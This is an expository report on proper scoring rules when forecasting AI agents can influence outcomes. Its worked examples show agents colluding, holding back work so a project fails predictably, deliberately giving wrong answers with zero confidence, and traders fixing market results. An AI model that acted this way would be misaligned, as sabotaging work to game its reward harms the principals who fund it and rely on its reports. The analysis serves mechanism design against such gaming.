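# When forecasting agents coordinate on outcomes they can predict

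## Forecasting a result you help to produce

A scoring rule is a formula that calculates a forecaster's payment (or, for an AI system in training, its reward) from the forecast and the event that followed. Scoring rules come from meteorology, and most of the theory assumes that forecasters cannot influence the event, just as a weather service cannot make it rain. AI agents often can influence the events they forecast. For example, several agents may build a program together while each reports a probability that it will pass its tests. Rewarding the group for accuracy can give it a reason to make the result predictable, even when the surest way to do so is to let the program fail.

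An *agent* here is a system that reports a forecast and also takes an action that affects the forecasted result. The *principal* is the person or institution that receives the forecasts, decides how they are scored, and cares about the result.

### Paying for an honest probability

A probability forecast of a yes-or-no event is a number p between 0 and 1. A single event can't show such a forecast to be right or wrong, since an event with a 70% chance of happening still has a 30% chance of not happening. But the principal can choose a payment rule under which an honest forecast earns the most on average.

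The obvious way to pay a forecaster, giving her the probability she assigned to whatever then happened, fails because it can reward lying. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a forecaster believes that tomorrow will be sunny with probability 70%, cloudy with 20% and rainy with 10%. On average, she earns 0.54 if she reports those numbers (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1) and 0.70 if she says that sunshine is certain.

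A *proper scoring rule* is a payment for forecasts that is highest in expectation when the agent reports its true belief. It is *strictly* proper if no other report does as well. A flat fee is proper but not strictly proper, and it gives the agent no incentive to be honest. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game, and John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general property, in 1956. The examples below use Brier's rule. The *Brier score* for a reported probability p is 1 − (o − p)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Waghmare and Ziegel, like most recent authors, write it as a penalty, (p − o)², where lower is better, but the incentives are the same.

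Take an agent that believes success has probability 0.7 and can do nothing about it. If it reports 0.7, it gets 0.91 after a success and 0.51 after a failure, which averages 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. If it reports 0.9, it gets 0.99 or 0.19, which averages 0.75. The exaggeration costs 0.04, the square of the distance between 0.9 and 0.7. That holds generally: when the true probability is q and the report is p, the expected score is

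1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it vanishes when p = q.

### The pull toward certainty

With an honest report, the expected score is 1 − q(1 − q). For a weather forecaster, this value is a matter of luck, because some days are harder to call than others. An agent that can influence q can raise its expected score by moving q further from 1/2.

| True probability q | Expected score of an honest forecast |
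|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

The score is lowest when success and failure are equally likely. It is highest when the agent knows which will happen, and it is the same for certain failure as for certain success.

A forecaster can get a high Brier score with little skill or knowledge. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of how well language models' stated confidence matches their accuracy, gives a baseline penalty of 0.1875 for a model that guesses at random among four answers and honestly states 25% confidence. That is 0.8125 on the scale used here. A model that gets 70% of its answers right and states 70% confidence each time scores only 0.79. The random guesser scores higher because it is easier to be right that a random guess is probably wrong.

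Strictly proper scoring rules in general create this pull, not only Brier's. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, states that all strictly proper rules give higher expected scores when the underlying distribution is more extreme. This is slightly too strong. Strict propriety guarantees only that the honest score, plotted against q, is a strictly convex curve (Waghmare and Ziegel give the same fact for penalties, where the curve is concave), so its highest point is always at an end. If the rule treats success and failure alike, both ends are equally high. But a principal can add a bonus for success to any proper rule and still reward honest reporting, because the bonus does not depend on the report. This bonus lifts the success end above the other.

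A similar problem has already come up in training language models. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give an answer together with its confidence in that answer, with a Brier term in the reward. Because the model chooses the answer, it has control over whether the answer is correct, which is the event it is forecasting. If the reward were only the Brier term, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score perfectly. Damani and colleagues raise this worry and address it by adding 1 to the reward for a correct answer. An honest answer with probability q of being right then earns q² on average, which rises from 0 to 1 as q does, so answering wrong on purpose earns the least.

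The size of the bonus matters. If a logarithmic penalty replaces the Brier term, an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, earns about −0.19 on average, so a bonus of 1 is too small to make it the better choice. With the Brier version, a model trained on multi-step factual questions had an average gap of 0.03 between confidence and accuracy, compared with 0.37 for a model trained on correctness alone. Its accuracy was only slightly lower (62.1% against 63.0%). The fix requires a trainer who can identify the good answer and is willing to reward it.

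### Hidden action

A principal can reasonably want forecasts from the agents doing the work, since they often know the most about it. For example, when agents write a program together, each knows whether it tested its own part, while the principal may see only whether the whole program runs.

A *hidden action* is something an agent does toward the result that cannot be observed by the principal, who sees only the joint result. Economists call the resulting problem moral hazard. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) illustrates it with a university group project in which the students share a grade and the professor cannot see who did what, so a student may rationally leave the work to the others. The classic treatment is *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982). Suppose an hour of one agent's work would add 10 to the team's output and cost that agent 6. The work is worth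 doing, but if the agent receives half of the team's output, it would gain only 5, which is less than its cost, so it stays idle.

The self-interested agent of the theory is a good model of some current language models under some conditions, and a poor model of others. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) built a text game in which an agent can keep a small reward or pay to uncover a hidden hazard in another agent's task. He varied the cost of paying and the agent's share of the team's reward. GPT-5.6 Sol switched from keeping to paying almost exactly where Holmstrom's arithmetic predicts, with an average error of 0.013 in the share. Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of the cases where it stood to lose by paying, although it answered questions about the payoffs perfectly.

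Scoring forecasts seems to avoid the problem of hidden action. The principal cannot score effort, but it can compare each agent's forecast with the joint result without working out who deserves the credit. In *individual scoring*, each agent receives a proper score on its own forecast, whatever the others report. The forecasts might also reveal something about the hidden actions. If one agent reports 0.70 and another 0.35, the second may know that some work was not done.

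Under individual scoring, however, an agent's hidden action affects its pay only by changing how predictable the result is.

### Collusion without a conspiracy

When each agent's payoff depends on what the others do, the usual tool is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices, one for each agent, such that no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. For example, everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right, because a driver who switched sides alone would be worse off. A group can therefore have several equilibria, some much worse than others for people outside the group. Hudson also uses a stricter notion, the *strong equilibrium*, in which no subset of the agents can switch together so that at least one of them gains and none loses.

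Each agent here chooses both an action and a forecast. In a *collusive equilibrium*, the agents coordinate their actions and forecasts on a result that rewards them well. They can do this without a cartel's secret meetings, threats against cheats or arrangements for dividing the spoils.

Agents can coordinate without exchanging messages, because an equilibrium only requires each agent to correctly predict what the others will do. Agents that have worked together many times could learn to make these predictions. Copies of the same model might do so on the first try, by reasoning in the same way.

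They need no side payments either. In a price-fixing cartel, one firm's extra sale is often another's loss, so someone has to be bought off. Under individual scoring a certain result gives every agent the top score at the same time, and an agent with the top score has nothing to gain from cheating. (Zero-sum scoring, which subtracts the other agents' average score from each agent's own, goes after this common interest directly.)

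### Two channels of influence

A forecaster can influence the event it forecasts in two ways, and the literature on one of them is far larger.

In the first case, other people react to the forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this effect its name, with the example of a bank that judges a loan applicant risky and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast can also make its outcome less likely, since a forecast of crime in a district may bring in police who deter it. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes two ways a forecaster can do well, which are learning the pattern in the world and steering the world toward a pattern that is easier to forecast.

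Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin whose bias responds to the forecast. For example, suppose the chance of heads is 0.70 plus one fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.50. A forecast of 0.75 produces a chance of 0.75, so it is exactly right, and it scores 0.8125 on average. A forecast of about 0.83 is too high, since it raises the chance only to about 0.77, but it scores slightly more, 0.8167, because the gain from making the coin more predictable outweighs the penalty for the error.

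A *self-fulfilling forecast* is one that is accurate once the effects of making it and acting on it are included, such as the 0.75 in the coin example. There may be several in the same situation. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. In their example, 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-fulfilling. By the formula above, 10% and 90% each score 0.91, while 60% scores 0.76. The Brier score therefore favors the two extremes equally, even though the bank probably survives under one and probably collapses under the other. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that for every strictly proper rule there are situations where the highest-scoring forecast is inaccurate, even though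 an accurate one exists.

In the second channel, the forecaster acts on the result directly. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) gives the example of a member of Congress who bets on the result of a vote and then votes in it. Acting on the world so that one's forecast scores better is called *outcome manipulation*, and it works even if nobody reads the forecast.

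Most theory covers the first channel. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes its field as the study of how the world changes in response to a deployed model's predictions. In 2023, Oesterheld and colleagues could cite only a few authors in the scoring-rule literature who had studied agents that manipulate the world after forecasting it. Coordination among forecasting agents depends on this second channel, and remedies for the first do not automatically work against it. To block the first channel, a principal can keep the forecast sealed until the event is over or, as Hudson discusses, ask for separate forecasts conditional on each way it might respond. Neither remedy stops an agent from quietly leaving its share of the work undone. Checking the forecast's accuracy would not expose the manipulation either, because an agent that has made failure certain can truthfully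 report a 0% chance of success.

### The two-agent project

This report uses one small invented example to compare different scoring designs on the same numbers.

Two agents carry out a project that can succeed or fail. Each privately chooses whether to work or hold back, and at the same time reports a probability of success. Neither sees the other's choice or forecast before making its own. The principal sees both forecasts and the result, but not who worked.

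| Who works | Probability of success | Expected score of an accurate forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| One | 0.35 | 0.7725 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 |

The principal wants the project to succeed, but each of the two agents wants only the highest payment it can get. The agents don't mind working, at least to begin with, so if they hold back, the scoring is the cause. Because they report simultaneously, no forecast can change what anyone does, which rules out the first channel and leaves only the second.

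The last column assumes that each agent knows what its partner is doing. Suppose instead that one agent works and thinks its partner is equally likely to work or hold back. Its honest forecast is 0.525, halfway between 0.70 and 0.35, and its expected score is about 0.751. If it could foresee the partner's choice, its score would average about 0.781 over the two cases. An agent in this project therefore gains from being able to predict its partner's behavior, whether the partner works or holds back.

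## How a group comes to prefer a predictable result

Suppose that the principal uses individual scoring for the two-agent project, and that each agent correctly foresees what its partner will do and forecasts accurately. Its expected score then depends only on who works:

| | Partner works | Partner holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Agent works | 0.79 | 0.7725 |
| Agent holds back | 0.7725 | 1 |

If both agents work and report 0.70, each expects a payment of 0.79. If one agent held back alone, the chance of success would fall to 0.35, and that agent would expect only 0.7725 even if it changed its forecast to 0.35. If both hold back and report 0, the project always fails and each is sure to receive 1. An agent that started working alone would again face a 0.35 chance of success and expect at most 0.7725. Both patterns are therefore Nash equilibria, but both agents earn more when they hold back.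 The principal then receives perfectly accurate forecasts of a failed project and pays a total of 2, compared with an expected 1.58 when both agents work.

The equilibrium in which both work is also fragile. It is not a strong equilibrium, because both agents gain if they can switch together. It also requires each agent to be nearly certain that the other will work. If an agent thinks its partner will work with probability w, the project succeeds with probability 0.35 + 0.35w if the agent works and 0.35w if it holds back. The agent's expected score is higher for whichever probability is further from 1/2, so working is better only if w is above 13/14, or about 0.93, and an agent that is 90% sure its partner will work does better by holding back.

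### When one agent is enough

Suppose now that the program needs both halves to run at all, so the chance of success with one agent working is 0 instead of 0.35. An agent that holds back then knows that the project will fail. It forecasts a 0 probability of success and scores 1, which beats the 0.79 it would get by working alongside its partner. It doesn't have to coordinate with its partner or guess what its partner will do.

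A partner that keeps working and reporting 0.70 gets 0.51. If it foresees the failure, it can report 0 as well and get 1, whether or not it works. In every equilibrium of this version, failure is certain.

If a lone worker would succeed with probability below 0.30, a single agent gains by holding back, because the result is then more predictable than when both agents work and succeed with probability 0.70. The original project, at 0.35, is just above that threshold, so neither agent gains by holding back alone. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, finds a similar problem when a forecaster influences the event through the forecast itself. Strictly proper scoring rules fail to deter a single forecaster from this kind of manipulation.

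### The general argument

A different proper scoring rule or different probabilities would change these numbers but not the basic problem. Suppose the members of a group agree that success has probability q and all submit the same report. Let V(q) be the most they can expect to receive in total from any such report.

1. Fix a report. The group's total payment is one number after a success and another after a failure, so its expected total is a straight line in q. If the two agents both report 0.70, they get 1.82 together after a success and 1.02 after a failure, and the line is 1.02 + 0.80q.

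2. The group can choose any report, so V(q) is the height of the highest line at q. A curve built this way is *convex*, meaning that between any two of its points it never rises above the straight line joining them.

3. Suppose that honesty is the group's only best report. Take any q between two other probabilities, a and b. The line for reporting q touches V at q. At a and b it lies strictly below V, because there a different report pays more. V(q) must then lie strictly below the straight line joining V(a) and V(b), which makes V *strictly* convex.

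4. It follows that V(q) is smaller than the larger of V(a) and V(b). Whatever range of probabilities the group can bring about, the best one for the group is at one end of the range.

For two agents scored by the Brier rule, V(q) = 2 − 2q(1 − q), which is 1.58 at q = 0.70 and 2 at q = 0.

The single-forecaster version of this argument is standard. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) illustrates it by drawing each possible report as a line that touches a convex curve from below. Oesterheld and colleagues use the argument to show that when several forecasts would each be self-fulfilling, the best-scoring one is always the highest or the lowest available. To extend the argument to a group, we only need to add up the members' payments. If members can submit different reports, the group has more lines to choose from, and V is still convex.

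A principal could choose a rule that makes V constant, so that the group has no reason to prefer one result to another, but the group would then also have no reason to report what its members believe. Take a report that is best for the group at some q strictly between 0 and 1. Its line touches the flat V at that point and never rises above it. Because the line is straight, it must be flat too, so the same report is just as good at every other q. The group can agree on that report in advance and submit it whatever its members believe, without doing any worse.

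No rule can strictly reward a whole group for honesty and also leave it indifferent to the result. With Brier scores, the two incentives can be the same size. If failure is certain and the group reports 0.50, each agent loses 0.25. Each agent also gains 0.25 when the group turns an even chance of success into certain failure. Dividing all the scores by ten would make it easier for other rewards to outweigh the incentive to make the result predictable, but it would weaken the incentive to be honest by the same factor.

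### Three ways out

The principal can make V constant with zero-sum scoring, where the agents' payments sum to zero no matter what they report. The group then has no stake in the result, but it also no longer loses anything by lying together, so any honesty has to come from competition among its members.

The principal can instead tilt V toward the results it wants, for example by adding a bonus for success. This preserves the incentive to report honestly. The group still prefers an extreme result, but if the bonus is large enough, it prefers the same extreme as the principal. For this to work, the principal must know which result is good and be able to pay a large enough bonus for it.

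The last possibility is to stop the agents from acting as one group. V is what they could get by choosing their actions and reports together, and agents that can't coordinate may never reach it. But making them unsure of each other is not enough, because in the two-agent project an agent that doubts its partner has a reason to hold back. Separating the agents helps only if each one, deciding alone, has a reason to work. It can't help under individual scoring when one agent can guarantee failure by itself, since the convexity argument also applies to a single agent.

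### Rules built to resist collusion

Existing work on collusion among forecasters deals with experts who can't influence the event and can only agree beforehand on what to report. Chun and Shachter (2011) showed in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* that if such experts disagree about a yes-or-no event, they can coordinate their reports to raise their total payment whatever happens. This riskless gain, called *arbitrage*, is possible under any strictly proper rule applied to each expert separately.

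*Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives an example with three experts who think the chance of rain is 40%, 50% and 90%. If they report honestly, they earn 2.38 in total if it rains and 1.78 if it doesn't. If all three report their average belief, 60%, they earn 2.52 or 1.92. The extra 0.14 is the sum of the squared distances between their beliefs and the average (0.04 + 0.01 + 0.09), so it grows with their disagreement. The principal, who pays for the forecasts, pays more and gets identical reports that hide this disagreement.

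Zero-sum scoring prevents this only if the coalition includes everyone. Chun and Shachter prove that smaller coalitions of two or more experts can still gain what the experts they leave out lose. They had hoped to design a rule that resists cooperation but concluded that one was unlikely to exist.

The agents in the two-agent project agree about the chance of success and gain by changing it, which is a different problem from arbitrage. A rule that stops experts from coordinating their reports might still leave them a reason to coordinate on the result, and V shows whether it does. The table gives V for three agents under five rules, all based on the Brier score.

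| Rule | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.7 | q = 1 | Is V strictly convex? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual scoring | 3 | 2.25 | 2.37 | 3 | Yes |
| Same score for everyone, on a pooled forecast | 3 | 2.25 | 2.37 | 3 | Yes |
| Market scoring rule, starting from 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Arbitrage-free rule | 0 | −4.5 | −2.7 | 0 | No, but highest at both ends |
| Scoring Pairs and Scoring Rings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No, constant |

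The pooled forecast comes from *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (Conitzer, 2009). Each agent reports what it knows, the mechanism calculates one probability from all the reports, and every agent gets the same score for it. No agent gains by withholding information, even if it knows everything the others know. But if the agents can change the result, they also share an interest in making the event easy to forecast.

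A market scoring rule pays each trader for the improvement in score between the previous forecast and its own. Most of these payments cancel, and Conitzer notes that the total is simply the score of the final forecast minus the score of the first one. If the market opens at 0.50, the traders can expect (q − 0.5)² between them. (The next section takes up a model of traders who decide the result.)

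#### The arbitrage-free rule

Neyman and Roughgarden found the kind of rule that Chun and Shachter had thought unlikely. With three experts, and on the Brier scale used here, each expert gets its own score minus four times the score of the average of the other two forecasts. With m experts, the multiplier is (m − 1)². This makes a coalition's total depend only on the average of its members' reports. The rule also adds a term proportional to the average probability that the other experts gave to the actual outcome. With this term, any change in the coalition's average report lowers its total under at least one outcome. The term's coefficient must be either negative or large. In the table it is just below zero, so the term barely affects the payments.

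If all three agents submit the same report, each gets its own score minus four times that score, or minus three times the Brier score of the shared report. The group therefore does best by being as wrong as possible. If the project is certain to fail, each agent gets −3 when all report honestly and 0 when all report certain success. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* gives a similar example, in which experts who are all certain of the outcome do far better if they all report the opposite.

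This doesn't count as arbitrage, because the experts would lose by lying if the outcome they had ruled out happened. Outside experts face that risk, since they may be wrong. But agents that have made failure certain can submit the false report knowing that the outcome in which they would lose cannot occur.

Under this rule, V falls in a straight line from each end to a low point at q = 0.5. It isn't strictly convex, but the group still prefers a certain result to an uncertain one, and it lies as well. If the coefficient is large instead, the agents do best with a different lie, reporting certainty in whichever outcome is more likely. V is again highest at both ends, so the group's preference is the same. With only two agents, the coefficient can be zero, which reduces the rule to zero-sum scoring and removes the problem.

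#### Random pairs and rings

Neyman and Roughgarden recognized that their definition of arbitrage was narrow. They defined *expected arbitrage* as a joint misreport that every member expects to raise the coalition's total, and asked whether any strictly proper scoring rule prevents it. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* repeats the question and proves that the members can always divide such a gain so that each expects to benefit.

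Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, claims to answer the question with two randomized rules. *Scoring Pairs* collects the forecasts, matches the experts at random, and pays each one its quadratic score (equivalent to the Brier score) minus its partner's. *Scoring Rings* puts the experts in a random circle and pays each one its score minus that of the expert before it. The payments always sum to zero in a ring. In pairs, they always sum to zero if the number of experts is even, but only on average if it is odd.

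V is therefore constant, so the group as a whole has no reason to prefer a predictable result. The general argument also implies that a group with a shared belief can lie together without losing anything. Edwards acknowledges this, but replies that the shared lie is not an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to the truth on its own would gain while the others lost. This reply works if the agents decide separately, but not if they can bind themselves to a joint plan.

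The claim to have eliminated expected arbitrage doesn't hold for partial coalitions. The experts choose their reports before the random draw, and each is equally likely to face any of the others, so on average each gets its own score minus the average score of the others. This is zero-sum scoring, and Chun and Shachter showed that partial coalitions can exploit it.

For example, suppose a fourth expert joins the three who disagreed about rain but isn't part of their agreement. Under Scoring Pairs, two of the three colluders are paired with each other, so their payments cancel, and the third is paired with the outsider. If all three report 60% instead of their own beliefs, their total payment rises by about 0.047 on average over the possible pairings, whether or not it rains. The proof for Scoring Pairs doesn't rule this out because it covers only what an expert can gain from their own misreport,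 not what the coalition gains in total.

Agents that influence the result can exploit this weakness by changing the result as well as by reporting falsely. If colluding members of a group know what they are going to do and an outsider doesn't, their expected total is strictly convex in q as long as the outsider's forecast stays fixed, so they gain by pushing the result away from what the outsider predicted.

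## A market in which the traders decide the result

In the two-agent project, both agents report at the same moment, so each has to guess what the other will do. In a prediction market, agents forecast in turn and every forecast is public. The next agent can then learn from a forecast what the previous agent plans to do, which makes it easier for them to coordinate on a result. In *Trading On A Rigged Game* (2016), Chakraborty and Das analyzed such a market when the traders also decide the result. Their model, which they outlined in 2014 in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, is the closest formal treatment of forecasting agents that coordinate on a result.

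### How a market scoring rule pays

The traders use a market scoring rule, which *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes as a cross between a scoring rule and a betting market. The current forecast is called the *price*. Anyone can change it, and a trader who does so earns the improvement in score, or pays the difference if the score gets worse.

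Suppose the price of a yes-or-no event opens at 0.50 and a trader moves it to 0.80. On the Brier scale, she gains 0.96 − 0.75 = 0.21 if the event happens and loses 0.75 − 0.36 = 0.39 if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is 0.80, her average gain is 0.09, the square of the distance she moved the price. A trader who agrees with the current price can leave it alone and receive nothing.

The person who funds a market that opens at 0.50 pays at most 0.25 on the Brier scale, however many people trade, because the intermediate scores cancel. As long as the traders can't affect the event, this money pays for information.

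### Alice and Bob

Chakraborty and Das's two traders, Alice and Bob, each start with a private signal, which is either 0 or 1. Later each casts a vote, also 0 or 1, and the result is the average of the two votes: 0, 1/2 or 1. A vote can stand for any action that affects the result. In a market on a software release date, an agent's signal might tell it whether it can finish its part on time, and its vote would be whether it actually does so. (The model also fits some earlier classroom markets, in which students bet on the ratings they were giving their instructors.)

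The market opens at 1/2. Alice trades first. Bob sees her price and may then trade. Both then vote simultaneously. Everyone knows the probability that Bob will stay out of the market and vote honestly, meaning that his vote equals his signal. Alice cares only about her trading profit, as does Bob when he trades.

Under the quadratic rule, which is the Brier score applied to an average vote v, a trader who moves the price from r to p receives (v − r)² − (v − p)².

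1. **Alice's trade reveals her vote.** If she sets the price at p, voting 1 instead of 0 changes her profit by p − 1/2, whatever Bob does. She therefore votes 1 if she raised the price and 0 if she lowered it, regardless of her signal.

2. **Bob knows the result before he trades.** Suppose Alice raised the price. The result will be 1 if Bob votes 1 and 1/2 if he votes 0. He can choose his vote in advance and move the price to exactly the right place.

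3. **Bob prefers the result that Alice's price missed by more.** His profit is the squared distance between her price and the result. The midpoint between 1/2 and 1 is 0.75, so he votes with her if her price is below 0.75 and against her if it is above.

4. **Alice goes as far as she can without provoking him.** If she is sure that Bob will trade, her best price is 0.75.

| Alice's price | Bob's profit if he votes 1 | Bob's profit if he votes 0 | Alice's profit |
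|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 if Bob votes 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.16 | −0.16 |

At 0.75 Bob is indifferent. If he votes 1, he moves the price to 1 and earns (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625. If he votes 0, he moves it to 0.5 and earns the same amount, (0.75 − 0.5)². In equilibrium he has to side with Alice. Chakraborty (2017), in *On the Aggregation of Subjective Inputs from Multiple Sources*, explains that if Bob opposed her at 0.75, she would prefer a price just below it, but she would always prefer one still closer to 0.75, so she would have no best choice.

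In the mirror image of this equilibrium, Alice lowers the price to 0.25 and both traders vote 0. Other scoring rules change only the thresholds. The upper threshold is 0.8 for the logarithmic rule and 0.7275 for the spherical rule.

Alice and Bob may both have signal 0 and still both vote 1. Chakraborty calls this a "fake world" in which the two pretend to agree.

### Where the profit comes from

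Alice's 0.1875 and Bob's 0.0625 add up to 0.25, which is the most this market can lose. The funder is paying for information and gets a perfect forecast of a result that the traders themselves decided.

Alice stops at a price of 0.75 instead of going to 1, which leaves Bob just enough profit to make agreement worthwhile, so she doesn't have to bribe him. She keeps 75% of the total profit under the quadratic rule, about 68% under the logarithmic rule and 78% under the spherical rule. But moving first isn't always an advantage. Chakraborty constructs a rule under which Alice's share is only about 47%.

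The shares also depend on how much of the result each trader controls. If Alice's vote counted for 80% of the result, the quadratic threshold would rise to 0.90, and she would earn 0.24 and Bob would earn 0.01. If her vote counted for only 20%, the threshold would fall to 0.60, and she would earn 0.09 and Bob would earn 0.16. In both cases, they would earn the full 0.25 between them.

An opening price other than 1/2 can make things worse. Hanson advises the funder to open the market at her own beliefs, which minimizes her expected payment if the traders can't affect the event. If they can decide the result, they earn more by choosing the one she thought less likely. Suppose she thinks a high result is likely and opens at 0.80. Alice and Bob could earn only 0.04 between them by making the result 1, but 0.64 by making it 0. Alice would lower the price to 0.25, Bob would lower it to 0, and both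 would vote 0.

### What the prices reveal

When Bob is likely enough to stay out, there is a different kind of equilibrium, in which Alice's price is her honest estimate of the average vote.

| | Collusive equilibrium | Revealing equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's price | A constant (0.75 or 0.25 under the quadratic rule) | Her honest estimate of the result |
| Final price if Bob trades | The exact result | The exact result |
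| Final price if Bob stays out | Alice's constant | Alice's estimate |

In both kinds of equilibrium, an outsider who checked only the final price would find it most accurate when Bob trades. But when Bob trades, he ignores his signal in voting and responds only to Alice's price, either by copying her vote or by opposing it.

Alice's price is more informative in the revealing equilibrium. Suppose she would put the probability that Bob's signal is 0 at 0.25 after seeing one signal and at 0.10 after seeing the other. If Bob stays out half the time, she sets the price at 0.75 in both cases, so nobody can tell which signal she has. If he stays out 98% of the time, she sets it at about 0.868 in one case and 0.941 in the other, so anyone who knows the model can work out her signal, even if she votes against it.

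Alice can be informative and truthful even in the collusive equilibria, which Chakraborty and Das describe as uninformative and untruthful. If each of her signals makes her think that Bob probably has the same one, she raises the price to 0.75 after a 1 and lowers it to 0.25 after a 0. As Chakraborty shows, her price then reveals her signal, and her vote is honest. Bob's signal stays hidden if he trades.

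### How often Bob must stay out

Suppose Alice thinks that Bob's signal is 0 with probability 0.25. Under the quadratic rule, the collusive equilibrium lasts until Bob stays out more than about 95.4% of the time. At that point Alice is indifferent between the collusive price, 0.75, and her honest estimate, about 0.858. Her average profits are:

| | Bob stays out | Bob trades |
|---|---|---|
| Alice sets 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
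| Alice sets 0.858 | 0.140 | −0.128 |

If Bob stays out, the honest estimate earns her only about 0.015 more, because 0.75 is fairly close to the average vote she expects, 0.875. If he trades, it earns her about 0.315 less, because he votes against any price above 0.75. The possible loss is about 20 times the possible gain, so she colludes unless the odds that Bob will stay out are better than about 20 to 1.

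In Chakraborty and Das's equations, the logarithmic rule can behave quite differently with other beliefs. Collusion ends when the probability that Bob stays out exceeds the threshold in the table.

| Chance that Bob's signal is 0 | Quadratic rule | Logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90.3% | 92.5% |
| 0.25 | 95.4% | 97.8% |
| 0.40 | 99.1% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 80% |

The difference comes from the logarithmic rule's higher threshold, 0.8. Suppose Alice has no idea what Bob's signal is and plans to vote 1. If Bob is sure to stay out, she expects an average vote of 0.75, which is below 0.8, so she can report it without provoking him. As Bob becomes more likely to trade and copy her vote, her estimate rises, reaching 0.8 when he trades 20% of the time. If he trades more often than that, an honest estimate would provoke him, so she stops at 0.8. Under the quadratic rule, her estimate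 is above the threshold of 0.75 if there is any chance that Bob will trade.

Traders can still coordinate when the price is honest. If Alice has no idea what Bob's signal is and he stays out 90% of the time, the logarithmic rule leads her to report an honest 0.775. But if Bob does trade, he still moves the price to 1 and votes with her. Her estimate is accurate because it allows for the chance that he will copy her.

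### The two-agent project as a market

Suppose the two agents trade in turn in a quadratic market that opens at 0.50 and pays according to whether the outcome is success or failure. Each agent then privately decides whether to work. An agent that raised the price gains if success becomes more likely, while one that lowered it loses, so each works only if it raised the price.

If the first agent lowers the price to 0.175, the second knows that the first will hold back. The second can work, which makes the probability of success 0.35, or hold back, which makes it 0. Both probabilities are 0.175 away from the price, so the second agent is indifferent, just as Bob was at 0.75. It moves the price to 0, and both agents hold back. The first agent earns 0.2194 and the second 0.0306.

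If the first agent instead raised the price above 0.525, the second agent would do better by lowering it and holding back. The most the first agent can expect if both work is 0.0094, at a price of exactly 0.525, so it chooses failure.

Individual scoring also had a fragile equilibrium in which both agents worked, but the market has no such equilibrium. Neither agent has to hope any longer that its partner will also hold back, because the first agent's price reveals its plan and gives the second a reason to go along.

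This would change only if the second agent very reliably stayed out of the market and worked. The first agent works if it is more than 13/14 (about 93%) sure that the second will do so. The threshold is the same under individual scoring, because in both cases the agent compares how far from 1/2 it can push the probability of success.

### Which assumptions matter

Chakraborty and Das assume that the traders have no stake in the result beyond their bets. A trader who wanted the software to ship on time, or who would be fired if it didn't, might refuse to collude. Voting also takes no effort in the model, and the votes together fully determine the result, so Alice and Bob can collude equally well on 0 or 1. In the two-agent project, even full effort leaves a 30% chance of failure, so the agents can guarantee only failure, which the principal doesn't want.

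The revealing equilibrium depends on Bob sometimes voting honestly for reasons outside the model. Bob doesn't choose whether to trade. If he could, he would always trade at Alice's collusive price, earning 0.0625 instead of nothing. Chakraborty points out that Alice would behave the same way if the honest Bob traded but still had to vote his signal. Keeping Bob out of the market therefore helps only if it keeps his vote honest.

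### More people deciding the result

Chakraborty and Das also consider honest voters who never trade. Suppose that one such voter joins Alice and Bob, making the result the average of three votes, and that Alice has raised the price. Bob thinks the outsider has an 80% chance of voting 1 if his own signal is 1, and a 30% chance if it is 0. His quadratic threshold is then about 0.77 with signal 1 and 0.60 with signal 0. At a price of 0.70, he sides with Alice if his signal is 1 and opposes her if it is 0, so his vote reveals his signal.

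There are still two kinds of equilibrium. When Bob is likely to trade, Alice sets an uninformative price at one of his thresholds, but his response depends on his signal. When he is likely to stay out, Alice prices honestly, and her price determines how he votes if he does trade. His own price then still reflects his signal, because it is his estimate of the result, which depends on how he expects the outsiders to vote. Chakraborty and Das's claim that his signal stays hidden in this case can therefore be true only of his vote.

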